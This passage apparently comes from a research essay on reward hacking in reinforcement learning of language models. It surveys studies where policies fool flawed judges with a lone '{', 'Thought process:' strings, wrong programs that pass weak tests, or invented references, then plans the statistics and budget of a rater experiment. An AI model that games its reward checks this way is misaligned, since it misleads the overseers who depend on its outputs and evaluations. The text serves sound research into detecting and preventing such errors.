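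- The largest single source contained 55 wrong programs, all different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating, such as programs written around the tests, found none.

There was some pressure in the other direction. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set, so all the reward in those groups went to wrong programs. To test whether growth only needed more time, Zhang preregistered a continuation with fresh runs of 800 steps in the second and third families. None of the 12 runs showed reliable growth in the share of such groups. This is good evidence against growth in the second family, but in the third, the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

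Even if the share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests stayed constant, the number of wrong programs that passed per attempt would rise, because the policies passed the tests more often as training went on. Zhang reports that this number did rise slightly in the third family under one of two estimates, mostly early in training, when the models were improving quickly.

The results differ greatly from the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed, but in both studies training depended on the exploits the policy already produced. Without planted patterns, the policy trained against a vulnerable judge produced only 5 trick answers in 76,800 attempts, and no takeover occurred. The results probably differ because a lone "{" can fool the judge on almost any problem, so every success strengthens the same behavior, whereas an incorrect program that passes one problem's three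 tests usually earns nothing on the next problem. Correct programs also earn the same reward as incorrect ones that pass.

Invented references lie between these cases. The titles and authors would differ from one answer to the next, but supporting a claim with a plausible reference works on many prompts. If reusability is what matters, errors should move more readily into references than into broken programs, which have to be wrong in a way that suits the particular problem. No experiment here tested this directly.

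The trick-word experiments by Egashira and colleagues support the idea that a model's existing behavior matters. They trained a separate policy for each of many three-token phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. When a phrase was common at the start and tended to appear with wrong answers, accuracy collapsed. When it was common and tended to appear with right answers, accuracy leveled off too early. Rare phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers generally died out and did no harm.

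In another of their tests, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost nothing earned reward at first. One model switched to Chinese. The other filled its answers with repetitive English words, which misled the software that identified the language. Nobody measured how often the untrained model did this, so training could have strengthened a rare habit or created a new one. At 256 outputs per step for 500 steps, a policy produces 128,000 outputs, and a habit that appears once in 10,000 would occur about 13 times even if training didn't strengthen it. With long enough training, the difference between selecting an error and learning one depends on how rare the error was at the start, and the audit before training would need a very large sample to tell them apart.

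### What the training record can't reveal

In all these experiments, the researchers saw the errors because they had a second, better checker. Moya and colleagues prove that without one, a team could log everything that happens in training and still not know whether the judge was accepting errors.

The proof compares two situations in which a judge accepts every reference that has a plausible format. In the first, all the references it accepts exist, and in the second, 30 of every 100 don't. The judge gives the same verdicts in both situations, and the policy learns only from those verdicts, so the outputs, rewards and updates also have the same probabilities.

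1. **Detection.** An alarm that reads only the training record goes off equally often in both situations. If it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there are no errors, it also catches errors only 5% of the time.
2. **Identification.** Even if the team knows that some accepted outputs are wrong, there are possible situations that disagree about any particular output and leave the same record. Whatever method the team uses to label it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.
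3. **Control.** A correction that makes errors rarer in one situation can make correct answers rarer in another, where the correct and wrong outputs have swapped places. No method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

The proof assumes that the judge never changes, never rejects a correct answer, and is the only source of information about correctness. The last assumption matters most, and real teams can often get this information elsewhere. For example, a developer who reads the outputs will notice that "{" is not a solution. Invented references are harder to spot because they look like real ones, which is also why raters accept them.

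In the rater experiment, raters from the arm with code execution could judge a sample of the no-tool policy's outputs, as long as their verdicts never entered the no-tool arm's training data. If they rejected a growing share of the programs, the team would have a warning of code errors before the gold audit. This would not reveal errors that neither group can check.

Moya and colleagues also tested how much extra checking is enough, using a very small language model that replaced the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The judge checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. The starting policy had learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the judge rejects. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

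The researchers then checked some accepted answers in full and used the results to push training away from copied hints. The final answers were correct 97.2% of the time when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% of the time when they checked one in four. This suggests that incomplete checking can help a lot, although the method corrects the training update, which differs from having a quarter of the raters use a tool.

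The arithmetic experiments give more reason for caution. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the flaw had only caused accuracy to level off too early, using the perfect checker at one step in ten was mostly enough. When the flaw had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker and learned to combine it with correct work. If raters use their tool on only some outputs, how often they need to use it may therefore depend on how badly the remaining error conflicts with a good answer.

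### From automated judges to human raters

These experiments are relevant to human feedback even though they involve no people, because a reward model is also an automated judge whose flaws stay fixed until someone retrains it. The competition for reward that Lyu and colleagues studied should therefore apply within a single round of labels. The experiments leave out what happens between rounds, when raters see the new policy's outputs and can change their minds.

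That omission matters most for obvious tricks. A person who has seen "Thought process:" in place of an answer a few times will stop accepting it, and the next reward model will penalize it. Flaws that raters can't recognize even after many examples are the ones likely to survive several rounds. They probably vary from output to output, like the wrong programs in Zhang's study, and those programs didn't become a larger share of what the tests rewarded. The cases where a single string took over are therefore likely to overstate how fast errors would move in the rater experiment.

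Other evidence suggests that a fixed judge can understate the problem. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a model that checked answers without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Human raters in Wen and colleagues' study also accepted more wrong programs after the model's training than before. If raters get worse at catching errors as the policy improves, training could favor an error in the third round that it didn't favor in the first.

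The models in these studies had between about half a billion and seven billion parameters, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. More capable policies will solve more of the prompts, which leaves less room for accepted errors, but they may also be better at exploiting the prompts they can't solve. In one of the repeats by Arunkumar and colleagues, the sufficiency check did almost no damage to a weak starting policy. After longer preparatory training improved that policy at the task, the same check did 0.087 of damage. They conclude that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the checker.

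Planting the patterns raises another doubt, because trick answers would normally make up far less than 1% to 4% of a policy's training examples. But planting isn't always necessary. Gupta and Joshi summarize one study in which 94% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:" when it was trained against a vulnerable judge, and another in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. For the rater experiment, the equivalent of planting would be to start with a policy that already invents references in a few percent of its answers. This is more natural than planting, and a team can check it beforehand.

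None of the studies measures whether errors move to what raters cannot check, because each has a single notion of a right answer. The 14 patterns are all ways to get reward without solving the problem, and the test suites all judge programs. Zhang's larger tests also had a small gap, as 1.25% of the programs they rewarded in the main runs failed the original tests. But the study didn't treat those failures as a separate kind of error, so it can't show whether closing one gap widened the other.

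Automated judges could still provide an inexpensive trial run. The team could build two judges from the pilot raters' results. One would accept the errors that raters without tools missed, and the other would accept the errors that raters with code execution missed. The team would then train a policy against each judge and count code errors and invented references separately.

The judges would have to match the raters on which errors they accepted as well as how many. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies in the arithmetic experiments didn't exploit a flaw that worked at random half the time. If real raters always accept the half of invented references that have well-known journal names, a simulated rater that accepts a random half could therefore miss migration that would occur with the real raters.

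If invented references rose in the rehearsal, the team would know that the raters' blind spots leave enough reward for errors to move, though real raters might notice the change and stop it. If they didn't rise, that would be weaker evidence, because the judges would copy the mistakes raters made on the starting policy's outputs, and a policy trained for several rounds may make errors that those raters have never seen.

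## How many training runs, and at what cost

The number of training runs limits the experiment's precision far more than the number of outputs audited from each. Automated judges made it practical for Lyu and colleagues to do 46 training runs. With human raters, every run needs its own labels and its own gold audit, so a team will be tempted to train a few policies and audit many outputs from each.

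### Why the training run is the unit

Auditors check 500 outputs from each policy, and all 500 come from the same training run. If the raters in that run happened to like long answers, or an early update happened to favor references, that affects every output. Auditing more outputs measures that policy more precisely, but it doesn't show what effect the tool would have in another run.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites to click a filter it had been ignoring. Five runs with different random seeds made the right click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test screens. Pooling the 105 test decisions, they reported a 95% interval of 44% to 63%. Treating the five runs as the observations instead gives an interval of about 5% to 100%, which is a fairer guide to what a sixth run might do.

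The same mistake in the rater experiment could make a cross effect appear where none exists. Suppose each arm has three runs with 500 audited outputs each, and the runs within an arm vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. A team that treated the 1,500 outputs per arm as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference between arms, when the real one is 3.6. The team would conclude that chance produces a difference of 4 points or more about 1% of the time, when it does so about 27% of the time.

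A single run per arm can't show how much results vary between training seeds. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, using two different rewards. The trained policies scored 0.520 and 0.549, and the untrained model scored 0.536. When they repeated the training with other seeds, the results varied by more than these differences, so they treated all three as equal.

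### The smallest effect the experiment can detect

The standard error of a cross effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(s^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs per arm, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs in the same arm, $p$ is the share of outputs that contain the error, and $n$ is the number of outputs audited per run. The 2 appears because the effect is a difference between two arms. Auditing more outputs shrinks only the second term in the brackets, while adding runs shrinks both.

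With $s$ = 4 points (an assumption), $p$ = 0.24 and $n$ = 500, the audit adds a chance error of 1.9 points to each run's rate, so measured rates vary by about 4.4 points from run to run. The true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. That multiplier is too low for small experiments because it assumes the team knows $s$. The team has to estimate $s$ from the same few runs, and a t-test, which allows for this, needs a larger effect.

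| Runs per arm | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect, by the formula | With a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 points | 10.1 points | about 14 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points | about 9 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points | about 6 points |
| 20 | 1.4 points | 3.9 points | about 4 points |

With three runs per arm, auditing an unlimited number of outputs would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 10.1 points to 9.1. Detecting the +7-point cross effect from the earlier examples takes eight runs per arm. Detecting a 4-point interaction between two tools would take about 39 runs in each of the four arms.

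### How much runs differ in published work

Published spreads vary by a factor of ten or more. They include the chance error in each run's test score, so the comparable figure is 4.4 points rather than 4.

When repeated training runs end with similar scores, it is mostly because the scores are averages or the runs started from the same model. *QLPO* (2026), which presents a method for shortening models' reasoning, reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points over three seeds, but each score was an average over five benchmarks. In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs that trained a small model to find items on a screen began from identical copies and ended within 0.9 points of one another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a model in five fields, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one on code reached 6.9.

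Other figures are closer to the assumption. In *What Broke & Why*, a self-published guide to reinforcement learning on small budgets, Verma (2026) reports a variation of about 5 points between seeds. Verma calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Its accuracy had a range of 7.7 points across three seeds, which implies a standard deviation between 3.9 and 4.4 points.

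The last study also measured how often the model failed to give its answer in the requested form, and that rate ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds. The rater experiment may also vary widely between seeds, because its outcome is also the rate of one particular fault. None of these studies gave each run its own group of human raters, which would add more variation.

If accepted errors reinforce themselves, the runs may also split into two groups instead of spreading around an average. Sahu and Pandey found signs of this in ten runs on their hardest task, where each run had about a 30% chance of failing badly, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.07 on a single task). If invented references took over in 30% of code-execution runs and stayed at the no-tool level in the rest, three runs would include no takeover 34% of the time, and five runs 17%. The team should therefore publish every run's error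 rate and register a threshold for a takeover, so that it can compare how many runs crossed it in each arm.

Experimenters can make runs more alike instead of adding more. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread in results between runs, so halving the spread cuts the number to a quarter. When Verma stored a model's weights in a more compressed format, the spread fell to about a third, and the runs needed for one comparison fell from 56 to about 7. In the rater experiment, the obvious way to reduce the spread is to use more raters per run, so that each person's habits have less influence.

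### What a handful of runs can prove

Because the researchers assign raters to arms at random, they can test a cross effect without assuming a distribution for the results. If the tool made no difference, each run would have given the same result in either arm, so every way of dividing the results into two equal groups was equally likely. An exact permutation test calculates the difference between the groups for every such division. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one.

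| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three runs per arm, even a very large effect can't be significant at the 5% level. With four, an effect can be significant only if every run in one arm has more invented references than every run in the other, since a single overlap raises the p-value to at least 0.057.

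Pairing runs raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. Zhang paired runs by seed and used a test that flips the sign of each pair's difference. Five pairs give 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031 one-sided and twice that two-sided. Pairing is still worthwhile if the paired runs are very similar, and some of Zhang's were because they began with identical outputs. In the rater experiment, two runs with the same seed would have different raters, so pairing by seed would probably help little.

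Testing several effects also requires more runs. An experiment that crosses code execution with citation lookup has four cross effects if auditors count code errors, citation errors and errors that neither tool detects, because each tool can affect the other tool's errors and the errors outside both. The Holm correction, which Lyu and colleagues used for their five main tests, compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on. Four runs per arm could never pass the first comparison, because their smallest possible p-value is 0.029, so the minimum is five. For an 80% chance of passing at 0.0125, the team needs about 40% more runs than for a single test. This is another reason to register a single main comparison.

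### Labels from the same rater

The judgments of one rater resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different people. If each rater gives $m$ labels and the correlation between two labels from the same rater is $r$, the variance of an average over all labels grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

With 200 labels per rater and $r$ = 0.05, the factor is 10.95. A batch of 4,000 labels from 20 raters then estimates their false acceptance rate about as precisely as 365 independent labels would. At an average false acceptance rate of 70%, a correlation of 0.05 means that individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

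Extra labels from the same raters add little information. Twenty raters can never provide more information than 400 independent labels, no matter how many labels they give, while 80 raters who give 50 labels each provide the equivalent of about 1,160. However, the team then has to recruit and train four times as many people.

The same arithmetic applies wherever observations share a source. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, ran five models on each of nine seeds. Because each seed also determined the topic and the false fact, results within a seed had a correlation of 0.69, and the 45 runs gave only as much information as about 12 independent runs. Statistical corrections for such grouping are unreliable when there are few groups. In that study, corrected and uncorrected standard errors differed by a factor of up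 to 2.6 with three seeds but by less than 2% with nine.

Each training run therefore needs its own raters as well as its own labels. Otherwise, the habits of 20 raters could produce a significant result in a permutation test even if their tool had no effect.

### What the experiment costs

The cost depends on the number of arms $a$, the number of runs per arm $R$, and the cost of each run's $L$ labels, $n$ audited outputs and $H$ GPU-hours at their unit prices.

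$$\text{cost} = a\,R\,(L\,c_L + n\,c_n + H\,c_H)$$

The following example has four arms with five runs each. All the wages, times and prices in it are assumptions, except for the GPU-hours.

| Item | Quantity per run | Dollars per run | Dollars for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4,000, at 10 minutes each and 40 dollars an hour | 26,667 | 533,000 |
| Gold audit | 500 outputs, at one hour each and 100 dollars an hour | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
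| Computing | 576 GPU-hours at 2 dollars | 1,152 | 23,000 |
| Total | | 77,819 | 1,556,000 |

This leaves out the researchers' salaries, rater training, platform fees and the control runs. An experiment of this size would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a cross effect of +7. Eight runs per arm would raise the chance to over 80%, at a cost of about 2.5 million dollars.

The 576 GPU-hours are roughly what Chandna and colleagues used for one three-day run. Their academic budget allowed only one run at a time, and 20 runs in a row would take two months. The example also includes only one training per run. Four rounds, each restarting from the initial policy, would raise the computing cost to about $92,000. Computing would still be a small share of the total at several times the assumed price.

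Wen and colleagues' payments to evaluators give a rough check on the example's wages. They paid 3 dollars for each correct judgment of a reading answer and 1.50 dollars for each wrong one. For a ten-minute check of a program, they paid from 1 dollar for a confident mistake to 9 dollars for a confident correct verdict. The example's 6.67 dollars per label is within that range. At 9 dollars, the labels would cost 720,000 dollars. The example needs more than 13,000 hours of rating, compared with 150 hours for their whole human study.

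Ten minutes per label may also be too little. Contractors in the CriticGPT study spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and at that pace the labels alone would cost about $2.7 million. Cen and colleagues note that describing a five-second video clip in detail can take more than ten minutes.

The gold audit is the largest item, and 500 outputs per run is more than this budget should buy. The most efficient number balances the price of another audited output against the price of another run:

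$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a run before the audit}}{\text{cost of auditing one output}} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}}$$

With the example's figures, this is about 180 audited outputs per run. Eight runs per arm with 180 outputs each would cost about $1.47 million, slightly less than five runs per arm with 500 each, and could detect an effect of about 7.7 points instead of 9. Only the final policies should get full audits, since auditing 500 outputs after each of four rounds would cost $4 million.

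The audit can shrink further if the script that scores the gold-reward run also counts the two main kinds of error. Auditors would then check perhaps 100 outputs per run by hand, to estimate the script's mistakes and to count errors that neither tool exposes. This would lower the cost of the example's audit from $1,000,000 to $200,000, but estimates of the errors that neither tool exposes would be less precise.

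### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Each arm could train all five policies on one shared batch of 4,000 labels, which would cut the cost of labels from $533,000 to $107,000. But the runs would then not show how much results vary from one batch of labels to another, and Sahu and Pandey's results suggest that this variation can be large. They separated the variation between their runs into its sources and found that the data a run happened to learn from explained 48% on the hardest task and less on two easier ones. The training seed explained at most 10%. Nearly all the rest remained even when they fixed both the data and the seed.

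Suppose that a run's labels account for half of $s^2$ in the rater experiment. If the runs in each arm share one batch of labels, the standard error of the cross effect estimated from differences between runs would be 2.2 points. The true standard error would be 4.5, because the noise in a single batch doesn't average out across runs. Training two policies per arm with separate labels would give a smaller standard error. Sharing also leaves each arm with only one independent observation, so no valid test of the tool's effect is possible. Sharing a batch to save on labels is reasonable only in a pilot.

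All the runs in the proposed experiment start from the same policy checkpoint, which makes the arms easier to compare, but the results then apply only to that policy. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limit in its own seed statistics, which come from one shared starting point and so leave out variation in the earlier stages of training. The starting point can determine the outcome. Lyu and colleagues started 33 of their main runs from three policies, and one judge was exploited with only one of those policies.

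A team could instead prepare three starting policies and give every arm the same number of runs from each. This would cost little, since preparing a policy takes only computing time. It would show whether migration depends on the starting policy, although two or three runs per arm from each policy would be too few to measure the effect for each one separately.

Best-of-n selection is an alternative to training the policy. The untrained policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Zhang cites a study in which best-of-n selection reproduced the inflated scores that came from training against a language-model judge.

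Selection could reveal a cross effect. In an earlier example, 30% of the starting policy's answers were correct, 60% gave wrong benchmarks and 10% invented references. If the reward model accepts answers at the same rates as raters and picks at random among those it accepts, answers with invented references make up about 9% of those selected in the no-tool arm and 14% in the code-execution arm. But selection is only a first step in the direction training would go. It can't reveal an error that grows over several rounds, or one too rare to appear among the sampled answers. It also saves little money, because computing is only about 1.5% of the example's budget, and each arm still needs separate batches of labels and an audit.

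Simulating the raters with an automated judge removes the cost of labels, and a scripted audit removes most of the remaining cost. At 2 dollars an hour, one of Lyu and colleagues' runs would cost about 10 dollars. At that price, a team could train 50 policies per arm and detect a cross effect of 2.5 points, if the spread between runs were the same as in the example.

But the judge may not make the same mistakes as people or revise its judgments as they would, so even a precise estimate from simulated raters may not hold for human raters.

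The team runs the planted-error test as a pilot to decide whether to train at all. The test costs about $11,000 for four arms if raters in each arm judge 200 flawed and 200 correct copies.

The team could make a second check after two runs per arm, when it has spent about 620,000 dollars. If the team expects the tool's own effect to be a drop of 16 code errors per 100 outputs, it could stop unless it sees a drop of at least 8. With a standard error of about 4.4 points, this rule would stop an experiment with the expected effect about 4% of the time and one with no effect about 96% of the time. Stopping at this point would save the remaining 930,000 dollars. The rule easily meets the 80% minimum that Zhang set for such checks.

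The rule should use only the own effect, and should end the experiment early only if that effect fails to appear. Stopping as soon as the cross effect looks significant would produce more false positives, unless the team had planned for repeated tests. The first eight runs also give a rough estimate of $s$. If the estimate were 4 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5, so the team should plan for somewhat more runs than the estimate implies.
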